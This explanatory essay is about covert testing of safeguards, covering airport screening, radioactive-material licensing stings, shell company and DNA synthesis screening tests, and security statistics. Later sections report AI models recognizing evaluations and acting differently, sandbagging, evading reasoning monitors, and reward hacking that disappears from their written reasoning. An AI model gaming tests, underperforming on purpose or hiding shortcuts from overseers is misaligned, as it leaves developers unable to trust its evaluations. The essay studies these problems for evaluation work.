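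In *Aviation Security* (April 2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened after the TSA covertly tested itself. In 2015 the TSA had created a process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. Its testers submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. Johnson (2019) updated the count for Congress in June 2019, in a document also titled *Aviation Security*. Eight weaknesses had been open for between 13 and 39 months, and the ninth had closed after two years because one office changed its policy. Three had waited four, five and seven months before the TSA put anyone in charge of them.

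TSA officials blamed complicated technology and changes of leadership and staff. GAO put part of the blame on a lack of deadlines, and the TSA introduced some in June 2019. The TSA also concluded that its existing test results were too unreliable for national analysis, partly because screeners sometimes had advance warning. In 2020 it started a new program to track detection rates over time and began requiring checks on equipment after installation. It added the checks because, according to GAO, tests in 2015 and 2016 had found scanners in use that no longer met detection requirements.

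These repairs improved how the TSA finds and tracks weaknesses, but they do not show whether screeners now miss fewer weapons. In March 2026 CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another classified audit had used undercover tests and raised serious concerns about screening procedures. Investigators questioned a 2025 policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. Five months after receiving the warning, the agency had not responded. Raw Story's *Kristi Noem accused of lying to Congress*, which draws on the CBS report, says the homeland security secretary falsely told lawmakers that "all of the recommendations" had been dealt with.

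### Radioactive material

GAO has also run its own covert tests. Several concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive material for medicine and industry and has agreements that let most states license it too. The material could be used in a dirty bomb, which spreads it with ordinary explosives. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. These tests focused on category 3, which is enough to cause permanent injury.

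GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes a test of whether a fake company could get a license to buy radioactive material. The NRC granted one, and sellers then agreed to supply a dangerous quantity of it. GAO also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew after examiners there said they would visit the company's office before deciding, as they did with every applicant. The NRC suspended its licensing program on June 1, 2007, and eleven days later issued guidance that generally required a visit or a face-to-face meeting before it granted a new license.

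The next test suggests that visits help when officials take them seriously. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators applied for licenses on behalf of three fictitious companies. In two cases, the visiting officials questioned the applicant and refused the license. In the third, the official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and GAO again got sellers to commit to a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. The NRC responded with training, and in 2019 it issued guidance that requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

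GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) tested sales rather than licensing. Two sellers shipped category 3 material to a buyer without a valid license. The investigators refused delivery, and the material was returned. A third order failed because the license was recognized as fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Pistole's objection about super terrorists would not apply here, because GAO's investigators used only public information and had no special access.

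The NRC replied that the public had never been in danger, reminded sellers of their existing duties, and pointed to a planned rule that would require them to check category 3 licenses with the authorities. GAO had recommended such checks in 2016. In March 2024 the commissioners tied 2 to 2 on the rule. The official notice, Federal Register (2024), says the Commission was "unable to reach a decision" and ends work on the rule. In March 2026 GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. The NRC had postponed work on harder-to-forge licenses and now expects to finish it in 2027.

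The NRC fixed the parts of the problem that its staff could fix by issuing guidance, but the part that required the commissioners to agree on a new duty for sellers is still unresolved after ten years.

### Firms that set up shell companies

A shell company exists on paper and has no real business. Many are legitimate, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is useful for laundering money. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify their clients. Governments had long measured success by whether countries adopted these standards. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 guest post by the political scientist Jason Sharman on the Global Anticorruption Blog, explains that frustration with such measures led to a test of what the firms actually do.

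In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe posing as customers, some ordinary and others resembling money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries and recorded whether the firms that answered followed the rules on identifying clients.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that a substantial number were willing to ignore the rules. Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less often than firms in developing countries. Firms in tax havens also complied more often than those in rich countries, although tax havens have the worst reputation for financial secrecy.

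Countries' reputations were probably misleading because people based them on wealth and general standing, without knowing how individual firms treated a suspicious email. Years of international pressure on tax havens may also have made their firms more careful, while firms in the countries applying the pressure attracted less attention. A buyer or regulator who took a rich country's address as a sign that a firm was careful would have made the same mistake as a visitor who trusted a website because of its TRUSTe seal.

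The experiment has a weakness that the airport tests do not, because a firm that never answers an email may have recognized a suspicious customer or simply ignored the message. Comparisons between countries are therefore most reliable among the firms that replied.

No single organization could reply for thousands of firms or order them to change, so the researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared what firms did with a record of how each country's written rules had changed. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a related test of thousands of banks and other intermediaries, many of which still accepted customers who posed a high risk of financial crime.

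### DNA made to order

Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories screen both the sequence and the customer, because some DNA could help a person recreate a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a review by researchers at the think tank RAND, traces the practice back more than twenty years. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonize their screening, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. The current industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, dates from 2009.

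In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt published a much larger test. Of the 38 companies they approached, 36 were willing to supply DNA that could help someone recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt, who runs a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called obtaining the DNA "surprisingly easy" and argued that companies should have to screen every order and ship hazardous sequences only to researchers with approval from a biosafety authority.

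The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a serious objection, because screening is supposed to let legitimate scientists buy dangerous material. The total of 36 does not distinguish companies that noticed the hazard, checked the customer and shipped the order, as their procedures required, from companies that shipped it without noticing the hazard.

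*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organization, describes a later design that could separate the effects of customer and hazard level. EBRC planned to vary both across orders in 2024 and 2025, and to summarize the results without naming companies.

The test also started a dispute about whether the companies or the law had failed. American law strictly controls the 1918 virus, but it did not control the DNA the companies agreed to supply, and no American law requires them to screen orders. A company could therefore follow every rule and still fail the test. Epstein and colleagues note that existing screening should flag a straightforward order for the virus's genome, so the result does not mean that 36 companies would sell it to anyone who asked.

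Both sides may be right. If the companies followed a standard that did not cover the danger, it would be unfair to blame them for breaking it, and the remedy would be a better standard. But their compliance would not be evidence that they would have prevented the harm. The test would then have exposed means-ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a rule that does not achieve its purpose.

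According to Epstein and colleagues, some experts regard screening requirements as largely performative because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that buy DNA. The consortium's reply partly fits this view, since it relies on trust in a well-known university. Other experts worry about buyers whom no institution supervises, so they think the safeguard has to work at the point of sale.

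The US government has fixed little since. A White House policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they followed a screening framework, but no agency had worked out how to verify the declarations. President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025. A replacement was due that August but had not appeared by June 2026. Bills before the US Senate and the EU legislature would make screening mandatory.

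In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers showed that some screening tools missed dangerous sequences designed with AI. The team helped develop a patch, and the patched software flagged all but 3 percent in a second test. Unlike a covert test of companies, this cooperative test covered only the software, so it shows that the tools improved but not whether staff respond properly to the alarms.

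### What small tests can show

Chance affects any small test, so results are often given with a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true failure rates that fit the result. For the 67 failures in 70 checkpoint tests, the interval runs from about 88 to 99 percent. If the true failure rate were below that range, testers would get 67 or more failures less than one time in forty. If it were above the range, they would get 67 or fewer just as rarely. The same calculation gives very different ranges for the other tests.

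| Test | Failures | 95% interval for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 67 of 70 | 88–99% |
| DNA manufacturers, 2024 | 36 of 38 | 82–99% |
| License applications, 2016 | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| Orders for radioactive material, 2022 | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |

Seventy tests are enough to establish that the screeners missed most of what these testers carried. A failure in a set of three tests proves that failure is possible but gives almost no information about how often it happens. The last two rows therefore don't show that controls on radioactive material got worse between 2016 and 2022, because there were too few tests and GAO tested different controls each time.

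A screening system that stops all of 20 staged attacks could still miss about one attack in seven. If a system misses a share f of such attacks, its chance of stopping all 20 is (1 − f)^20. At f = 0.14, that chance is about 5 percent (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). An attacker who made five independent attempts against such a system would get through at least once about 53 percent of the time.

As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. To show that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, testers need around 300 passes in a row, and for 0.1 percent they need around 3,000. An AI company that reports a perfect score for a filter should therefore say how many different attacks the testers tried.

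Comparing groups also requires large samples, and the main strength of the shell company experiment is its sample size. If 500 firms in one group answer and half comply, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 20 firms it would be about 22 points, and a real difference between rich and poor countries could easily go undetected.

The real uncertainty is wider than the table suggests, because these calculations cover only bad luck in drawing the sample. They assume that the tests are independent and represent the whole system, which is rarely true. Seventy airport tests that all used the same two or three hidden items would show how often screeners miss those items, but might be a poor guide to how often they miss others. The 38 DNA companies were also not a random selection from the world's manufacturers.

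### Detection and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the system flags. A machine that sounds an alarm for every passenger would detect every bomb, but it would be useless because staff would have to search everyone by hand or start ignoring the alarm. The published figures for airport checkpoints and DNA companies give only detection rates. The two DNA companies that did not supply the order may have recognized the danger, or they may turn away many legitimate customers too.

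Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate screening system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that DNA companies receive a million orders a year, of which ten are dangerous, and that their screening detects 95 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will catch nine or ten dangerous orders and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. If each alarm takes an expert two hours to resolve, the companies will need roughly ten full-time experts. Those experts will spend nearly all their time confirming that nothing is wrong, which can make them careless.

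Companies have felt this pressure for a long time. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, notes that screening tools are generally cheap, but reviewing the flagged orders takes highly skilled people. DNA has also become cheaper, and customers and manufacturers told the government that screening therefore takes up a growing share of the total cost.

Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2009 one group of companies was about to adopt a code under which human experts would check suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers tried to avoid that expense by proposing an automatic comparison with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper because it needed no human review, but it was less thorough. The two withdrew the proposal within months, after critics objected that many firms already used better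 methods. Under either approach, a company could have truthfully said that it screened every order.

Testers can include harmless cases to check whether screening stops dangerous requests without also blocking legitimate ones. The shell company researchers posed as both low-risk and high-risk customers. If a firm asks both for the same documents, or neither for any, its screening does not respond to risk. The difference in how a firm treats the two groups is therefore more informative than its strictness toward either one. AI companies face the same tradeoff when they set a misuse filter, since a filter can stop every dangerous request in a test by refusing most biology questions.

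### The weakest point

An average failure rate describes an attacker who picks a company at random, but real attackers choose their targets. If nine of ten DNA companies each stop 99 percent of dangerous orders and the tenth stops none, the average is 89 percent. An attacker who knows about the tenth company will face no screening, and improvements at the other nine will not stop that attacker.

Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* reports that GAO's investigators did not try to buy the largest quantities of radioactive material, because the controls on those are stricter. In avoiding those controls, they behaved as attackers would. Their success shows that the system as a whole had an easier way in, but it is not evidence against the stricter controls, which they did not test.

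DNA screening is especially uneven. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known manufacturers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but a test of the best-known companies would reveal little about the rest.

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from IFP, another American think tank, estimates that risk would fall meaningfully once about 80 percent of manufacturers screened their orders, as long as attackers could not tell which ones did. An attacker who picked a manufacturer at random would then have about an 80 percent chance of being screened on the first attempt.

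The argument depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If companies report suspicious customers to the police, a single order to a company that screens may end the plot. If they only decline the order, the attacker can try elsewhere, and after five blind attempts the attacker has a 67 percent chance of having found a company that does not screen (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). Epstein and colleagues say that companies find it difficult to report customers because they need to protect customers' trust and trade secrets.

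The 80 percent argument also conflicts with the public's interest in telling careful companies from careless ones. Publishing each manufacturer's test results would help honest customers choose well and reward good screening, but it would also direct attackers to the worst company. Publishing the results anonymously avoids this but lets careless companies hide among careful ones. A regulator could avoid both problems if a law let it see the names privately and force the worst companies to improve.

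### Repair after failure

Careful organizations also fail hard tests, so how an organization responds to a failure often reveals more than the failure itself. Once the attention has passed, an organization that installed a safeguard for show has little reason to spend money repairing it, but one that relies on the safeguard still does.

The clearest sign that a flaw has been fixed is a better result on a later test. After the NRC began visiting applicants, officials refused applications from two of GAO's three fictitious companies in 2016. The sample is tiny, but GAO could trace both refusals to the visits. The patched DNA software also passed a second test, but a fix designed against one known kind of attack may not help against a different kind.

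A recommendation marked as complete is much weaker evidence. GAO closed all three of its 2007 recommendations to the NRC as implemented, but later concluded that the NRC had not implemented one of them effectively. In 2006, GAO's investigators also brought radioactive material across the border into the United States without a valid license. The customs agency took corrective action that would have looked successful in 2007, but GAO checked in 2008 and again in 2018, and both times found that the agency had not carried out the corrections properly.

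Promises are even weaker evidence. Homeland Security announced changes within days of the 2015 leak, and in 2022 the NRC expected its new rule by late 2023, but neither announcement let outsiders predict what followed.

The time taken to fix a known weakness is easy to measure. GAO's figures for the TSA show that a good record includes when testers reported each weakness, when somebody took responsibility for it, and when the agency closed the case. But an organization with harder problems will look slower, since replacing scanners takes years while retraining staff takes weeks, and an organization that never tests itself will have no overdue repairs. The TSA's nine unresolved weaknesses were embarrassing, but the agency had at least looked for them and recorded them.

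AI companies could keep the same kind of record for weaknesses in their safeguards, listing each repair with the result of a retest. Outsiders could then see that a company had left a weakness unfixed for 39 months, even if they didn't know how the attack worked.

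## How knowing about a test changes its result

A retest can confirm a repair only if the people or machines tested behave as they normally would. Screeners pay more attention when they know a test is coming, and some products run differently when their software detects a test. AI models can also recognize tests, which makes it harder for both developers and outsiders to learn how the models behave in normal use.

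### Best performance and usual performance

In an announced test, the party being tested knows the time, the place or the tester. The result shows what that party can do when it tries hard, whereas a covert test shows what it usually does. For example, a driving test shows whether a candidate can stop at a red light, and a traffic camera shows whether the same driver still does so a year later.

An announced test works well for measuring ability. A screener who can't find a gun on an X-ray image during an exam is unlikely to do better at the end of a long shift. Passing the exam is much weaker evidence of how the screener will do on that shift, so measuring that takes a covert test. But failures in a covert test are harder to interpret. A screener who misses a hidden gun may not know what one looks like on the screen, or may have been watching the queue, and more training would help only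 with the first problem. Good exam results and poor covert results together suggest a problem with attention, staffing or habits.

Tests for dangerous abilities can reverse the usual incentive to do well. An AI company may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release if its model scores high, so it gains from a low score. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, an announced test can understate the model's abilities, so a low score does not rule out the dangerous ability.

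### How the airport agency tested its own screeners

The TSA uses both kinds of test, as GAO described in September 2016. Screeners must pass an annual proficiency review to keep their jobs. They take part of it on a computer and demonstrate practical skills, such as pat-downs and bag searches, away from working checkpoints, for example in an unused lane. From 2015, they could practice a practical skill up to twice before the attempt that counted. Screeners had complained that anxiety was hurting their performance, and officials credited the changes with that year's higher pass rates. Practice runs make sense in a test of ability, since nerves can hide a skill. But the higher pass rates are not evidence that screeners caught more weapons at working checkpoints.

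Another program falls between announced and covert testing. X-ray machines add fake guns and explosives to the images of passengers' bags, so screeners know that false threats will appear but not when. GAO found the results too incomplete to describe national trends, since nearly 14 percent of airports reported none in 2013. The TSA had not analyzed the results nationally because it saw the program mainly as a tool for local security directors.

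In the TSA's main covert testing program, local role players tried to take prohibited items through security about 6,500 times a year. The TSA keeps the results classified, but GAO described a check on their reliability. In 2015 a contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had against the local testers. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high, and GAO told Congress in June 2016 that the test data "likely overstated" screeners' performance.

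The most likely explanation is that screeners recognized the local testers. TSA officials already suspected this, because some airports scored much higher than others on the same tests. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding anonymous people to play the passengers. One airport relied on customs staff and on state and local government employees. A smaller airport used new hires, members of the National Guard, and staff from the Federal Aviation Administration and the FBI. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, suggests that some testers may also have warned the screeners or unconsciously given themselves away out of sympathy. He thinks tip-offs are far too common in both government and private security tests.

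A small invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Screeners find 90 percent of hidden items when they recognize the tester and 50 percent when they don't. If they recognize a share r of the testers, then

measured detection rate = r × 90% + (1 − r) × 50%

An airport where screeners recognize none of the testers would report a detection rate of 50 percent, one where they recognize half would report 70 percent, and one where they recognize all of them would report 90 percent. The third airport would look safest, although a smuggler the screeners didn't know would be equally likely to get through at all three.

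The contractor's testers were strangers to the screeners and had no stake in the local airport's score, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of independence. Zenko recommends both. Independence does not always make testers stricter. When the TSA stopped using an outside contractor to grade the annual review in 2010, pass rates fell, and officials said this was because the agency's own staff had scored less flexibly.

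After another six months of testing, the gap between the contractor's results and the local ones narrowed. Officials credited better communication with the airports' security directors. The gap would also have narrowed if screeners had learned to recognize the contractor's testers, and outsiders can't rule this out without the classified results. Some independent evidence does suggest improvement. HSToday reported that GAO observed 26 covert tests for its 2019 review and found that the TSA had become better at running them.

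Secrecy does not help if a test measures the wrong thing. In a separate program, evaluators covertly visited checkpoints about 640 times a year to see whether screeners looked professional, gave clear instructions and followed procedure. Average scores generally stayed above 80 percent through 2014. In 2015, the inspector general's testers got past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Both results could be accurate, because screeners can do well on everything the evaluators checked and still miss a bomb.

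### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Screeners can behave better when they recognize a tester without being told to, but a car must be designed to do this. Regulators traditionally tested new cars in a laboratory, using a published procedure that manufacturers knew in advance. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognized the official test and fully ran the emissions controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Volkswagen admitted using the software and said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

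The official test correctly measured what the cars could do, but regulators mistakenly treated it as evidence of what the cars did on the road. Checking the parts would not have corrected the mistake, since the emissions controls were real and worked when the software enabled them.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and still found excessive emissions.

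### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, an AI company does not have to program this recognition, because models learn from vast amounts of text and many tests look artificial. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets that found leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

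Sometimes a model's output includes a suspicion that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Evaluators had noticed the suspicion during a test for political sycophancy, meaning flattery of a user's political views, and called the test "somewhat clumsy". OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside its given scenario. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring.

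Evaluation awareness matters only if it changes a model's behavior, but it can then distort test scores badly. Suppose a model acts improperly in 1 percent of the tests it recognizes and in 10 percent of all other situations. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 2.8 percent. If the next version behaves the same way but recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5 percent. The developer could truthfully announce that improper actions in tests had almost halved, although the rate outside tests would still be 10 percent.

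Evaluators often look for this awareness in the reasoning a model writes before answering. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. (Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.) The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized as many but mentioned fewer.

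### The same tasks for different users

Evaluators can change one detail of a model's situation and see whether its behavior changes, rather than relying only on what the model writes about that situation. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, published an experiment of this kind in August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The experiment kept the tasks fixed and varied who the user appeared to be. It mainly used Claude Code, which can show the model the email address of the user's account.

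The researchers used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans. They included the invented people to separate the effect of a famous name from that of an affiliation.

For each identity, Claude worked through about 100 items per task. It chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions, graded answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Who was asking should have made no difference to the first three tasks. The average differences between well-known AI people and ordinary users were small but statistically significant:

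| Measure | Shift for well-known AI people |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as stated | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard question | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 percentage points |

Claude refused requests from the two groups at similar rates. Invented employees of the same organizations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points.

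Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. In 22 of the models, her name lowered confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 3 percent of their reasoning texts. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, did so in 30 percent, and GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64 percent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 percent. The effects on behavior did not fade as the mentions became rarer, so someone who read only the newest models' reasoning would usually have missed the effects.

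The study has several limits. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that hadn't, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. Most of the measures concern what a model predicts or judges, so the results may not carry over to consequential work. For the Claude Sonnet models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. Recognizing a researcher is also different from recognizing a test, and in the main experiment Claude explicitly mentioned a test in only 1.5 percent of trials.

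Even small shifts in behavior matter to evaluators because many alignment tests use invented names and companies, which a model may treat differently from the real people and organizations it encounters after release. The consortium of DNA manufacturers made a related objection, saying its members knew the test orders were connected with prominent laboratories.

### Similar scores from a more aware model

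In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning, but the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests.

Similar scores are less reassuring when a model has become better at recognizing tests. In the invented example above, if the version that recognizes 95 percent of tests had still scored 2.8 percent, its rate of improper actions in situations it didn't recognize as tests would have been 37 percent instead of 10. Nobody has published the real figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its behavior may not depend on recognizing tests, but its scores alone can't show whether it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra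 and Sol*, expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign of decline. Mowshowitz also thinks that, for now, monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they observe a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI had already acknowledged the general problem in September 2026, when it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

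### Sampling ordinary use

If models recognize tests, auditors can examine what they do outside them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors can't trust testing environments alone and must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by sampling random interactions because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

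Chiodo's approach, like driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads, has the advantage of measuring usual behavior. A few trips were enough for the cars because a car produces exhaust on every journey, but an AI model's most serious failures may be very rare. If a failure occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300,000 conversations.

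Steinhardt's objection would still apply to a much larger sample. If no customer has yet let a model run a company's payroll, even a complete record of its conversations won't show how it would do the job. And when the developer decides whether to release a model, the public hasn't yet had any conversations with it. A staged test can create the situation early, but the model may recognize that it's staged.

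Chiodo's method is therefore better for learning how often a known problem occurs in real use, while staged tests are better for finding problems that have not occurred yet. Covert testers at airports can do some of both, because they carry a rare item through an ordinary checkpoint. It is hard to make a staged case look ordinary enough to an AI model. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt told Krywko, referring to models that adapt to the user without showing it in their reasoning.

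### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also lose a warning sign by accident. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

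Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

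As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, of which it mentioned 888 and did not mention 112. If the total then rose by 26 percent, in line with the features in its solutions, it took 1,260 by the end and would have mentioned about 801 of them, leaving 459 unmentioned. Although the model was taking more shortcuts, anyone counting only the ones it mentioned would have seen a 10 percent fall, and anyone tracking its vocabulary would have seen a 61 percent fall.

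Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. That first run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. There is no evidence that a similar accident explains why the newer models in Transluce's study seldom mention the user.

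Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that follows this rule may publish reasoning that mentions shortcuts more often than the reasoning of a rival that trains its model not to mention them. An outsider who compared only the two models' reasoning could easily conclude that the rival's model behaved better.

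## Which security measures are linked to fewer losses

A company's record of past harm looks like a better guide to its safety than test results, because nobody stages the harm. Economists who study computer security have compared such records with the security measures companies use. They mainly study common crimes, such as data theft and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. These crimes happen often enough for researchers to count them, but the comparisons are easy to misread.

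### Why protection can appear to cause breaches

Companies that expect attacks buy more protection. Suppose 1,000 companies buy a product that halves the risk of a breach, and another 1,000 don't. Most of the buyers are tempting targets, such as banks, while most of the others have little worth stealing.

| | Breached with the product | Breached without it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
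| Rare targets | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All companies | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

The product halves the risk of a breach for both kinds of company, but buyers as a group are breached almost one and a half times as often as non-buyers. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think the product caused breaches.

Comparing similar companies solves the problem in this example, but not in every case. Many companies buy protection after a breach, so a survey a year later will find protection and breaches at the same companies. Large companies with good monitoring also notice and report more of their breaches. If two companies each suffer ten breaches, and one notices eight while the other notices three, the company with better monitoring will have the worse record.

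Woods and Böhme reviewed research on cyber harm in *SoK* (2021) and found that better security is linked to fewer break-ins once researchers account for the threats an organization faces and how exposed it is. This is especially true in studies that use several indicators of security. Without those adjustments, simple statistics can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, with more break-ins.

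*Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (Moore, 2024) explains the model behind this review. In that model, an organization's level of security affects both whether an attack leads to a break-in and how much harm a break-in does. Researchers can't observe that level directly, so they have to estimate it from signs such as which products the organization has installed.

The most common measure of harm in these studies is the victim's share price, which usually falls slightly after the company announces a breach. Very few studies measure financial losses, so Moore considers it a largely open question how much security spending reduces them. Woods and Böhme likewise concluded that the evidence could not yet show which measures effectively reduce harm. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), policymakers still can't compare measures by how well they reduce harm, and rely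 heavily on intuition and anecdote.

### The same reversal among Israeli companies

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed a compulsory government survey of 993 Israeli companies. Each company reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Each additional measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, even after the researchers controlled for company size, industry and internet use.

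As a sign that a company had adopted its protection before the attacks, the researchers used its response to a 2017 Israeli government security directive. They compared companies that said they had fully carried out the directive with companies that knew of it but had not. Using this stand-in, which economists call an instrumental variable, they found that each extra measure was associated with a 4.7-point *lower* chance of an incident. For the companies most at risk, adopting six basic measures, including prompt updates and strong passwords, cut the estimated chance from 80 to 42 percent.

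That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The method also assumes that carrying out the directive helped only by leading companies to adopt more of the listed measures. Vigilant companies probably run their measures better too, in which case part of the estimated effect comes from vigilance rather than from adopting more measures. An "incident" could also be a failed attack that security staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the companies that reported an incident said it had harmed them.

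### A randomized trial of phishing training

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who gets the protection. Few security measures have been tested this way, but training against phishing has. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Nearly every large employer trains its staff to spot them, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers.

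*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center in California. The center randomly assigned the employees to five groups of almost 4,000 and sent every employee one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page, either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

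The share of employees who clicked was on average 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. After adjustment for differences such as which emails people received, trained employees had 9.5 percent lower odds of clicking. The effect was statistically significant but small, and by the eighth month 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

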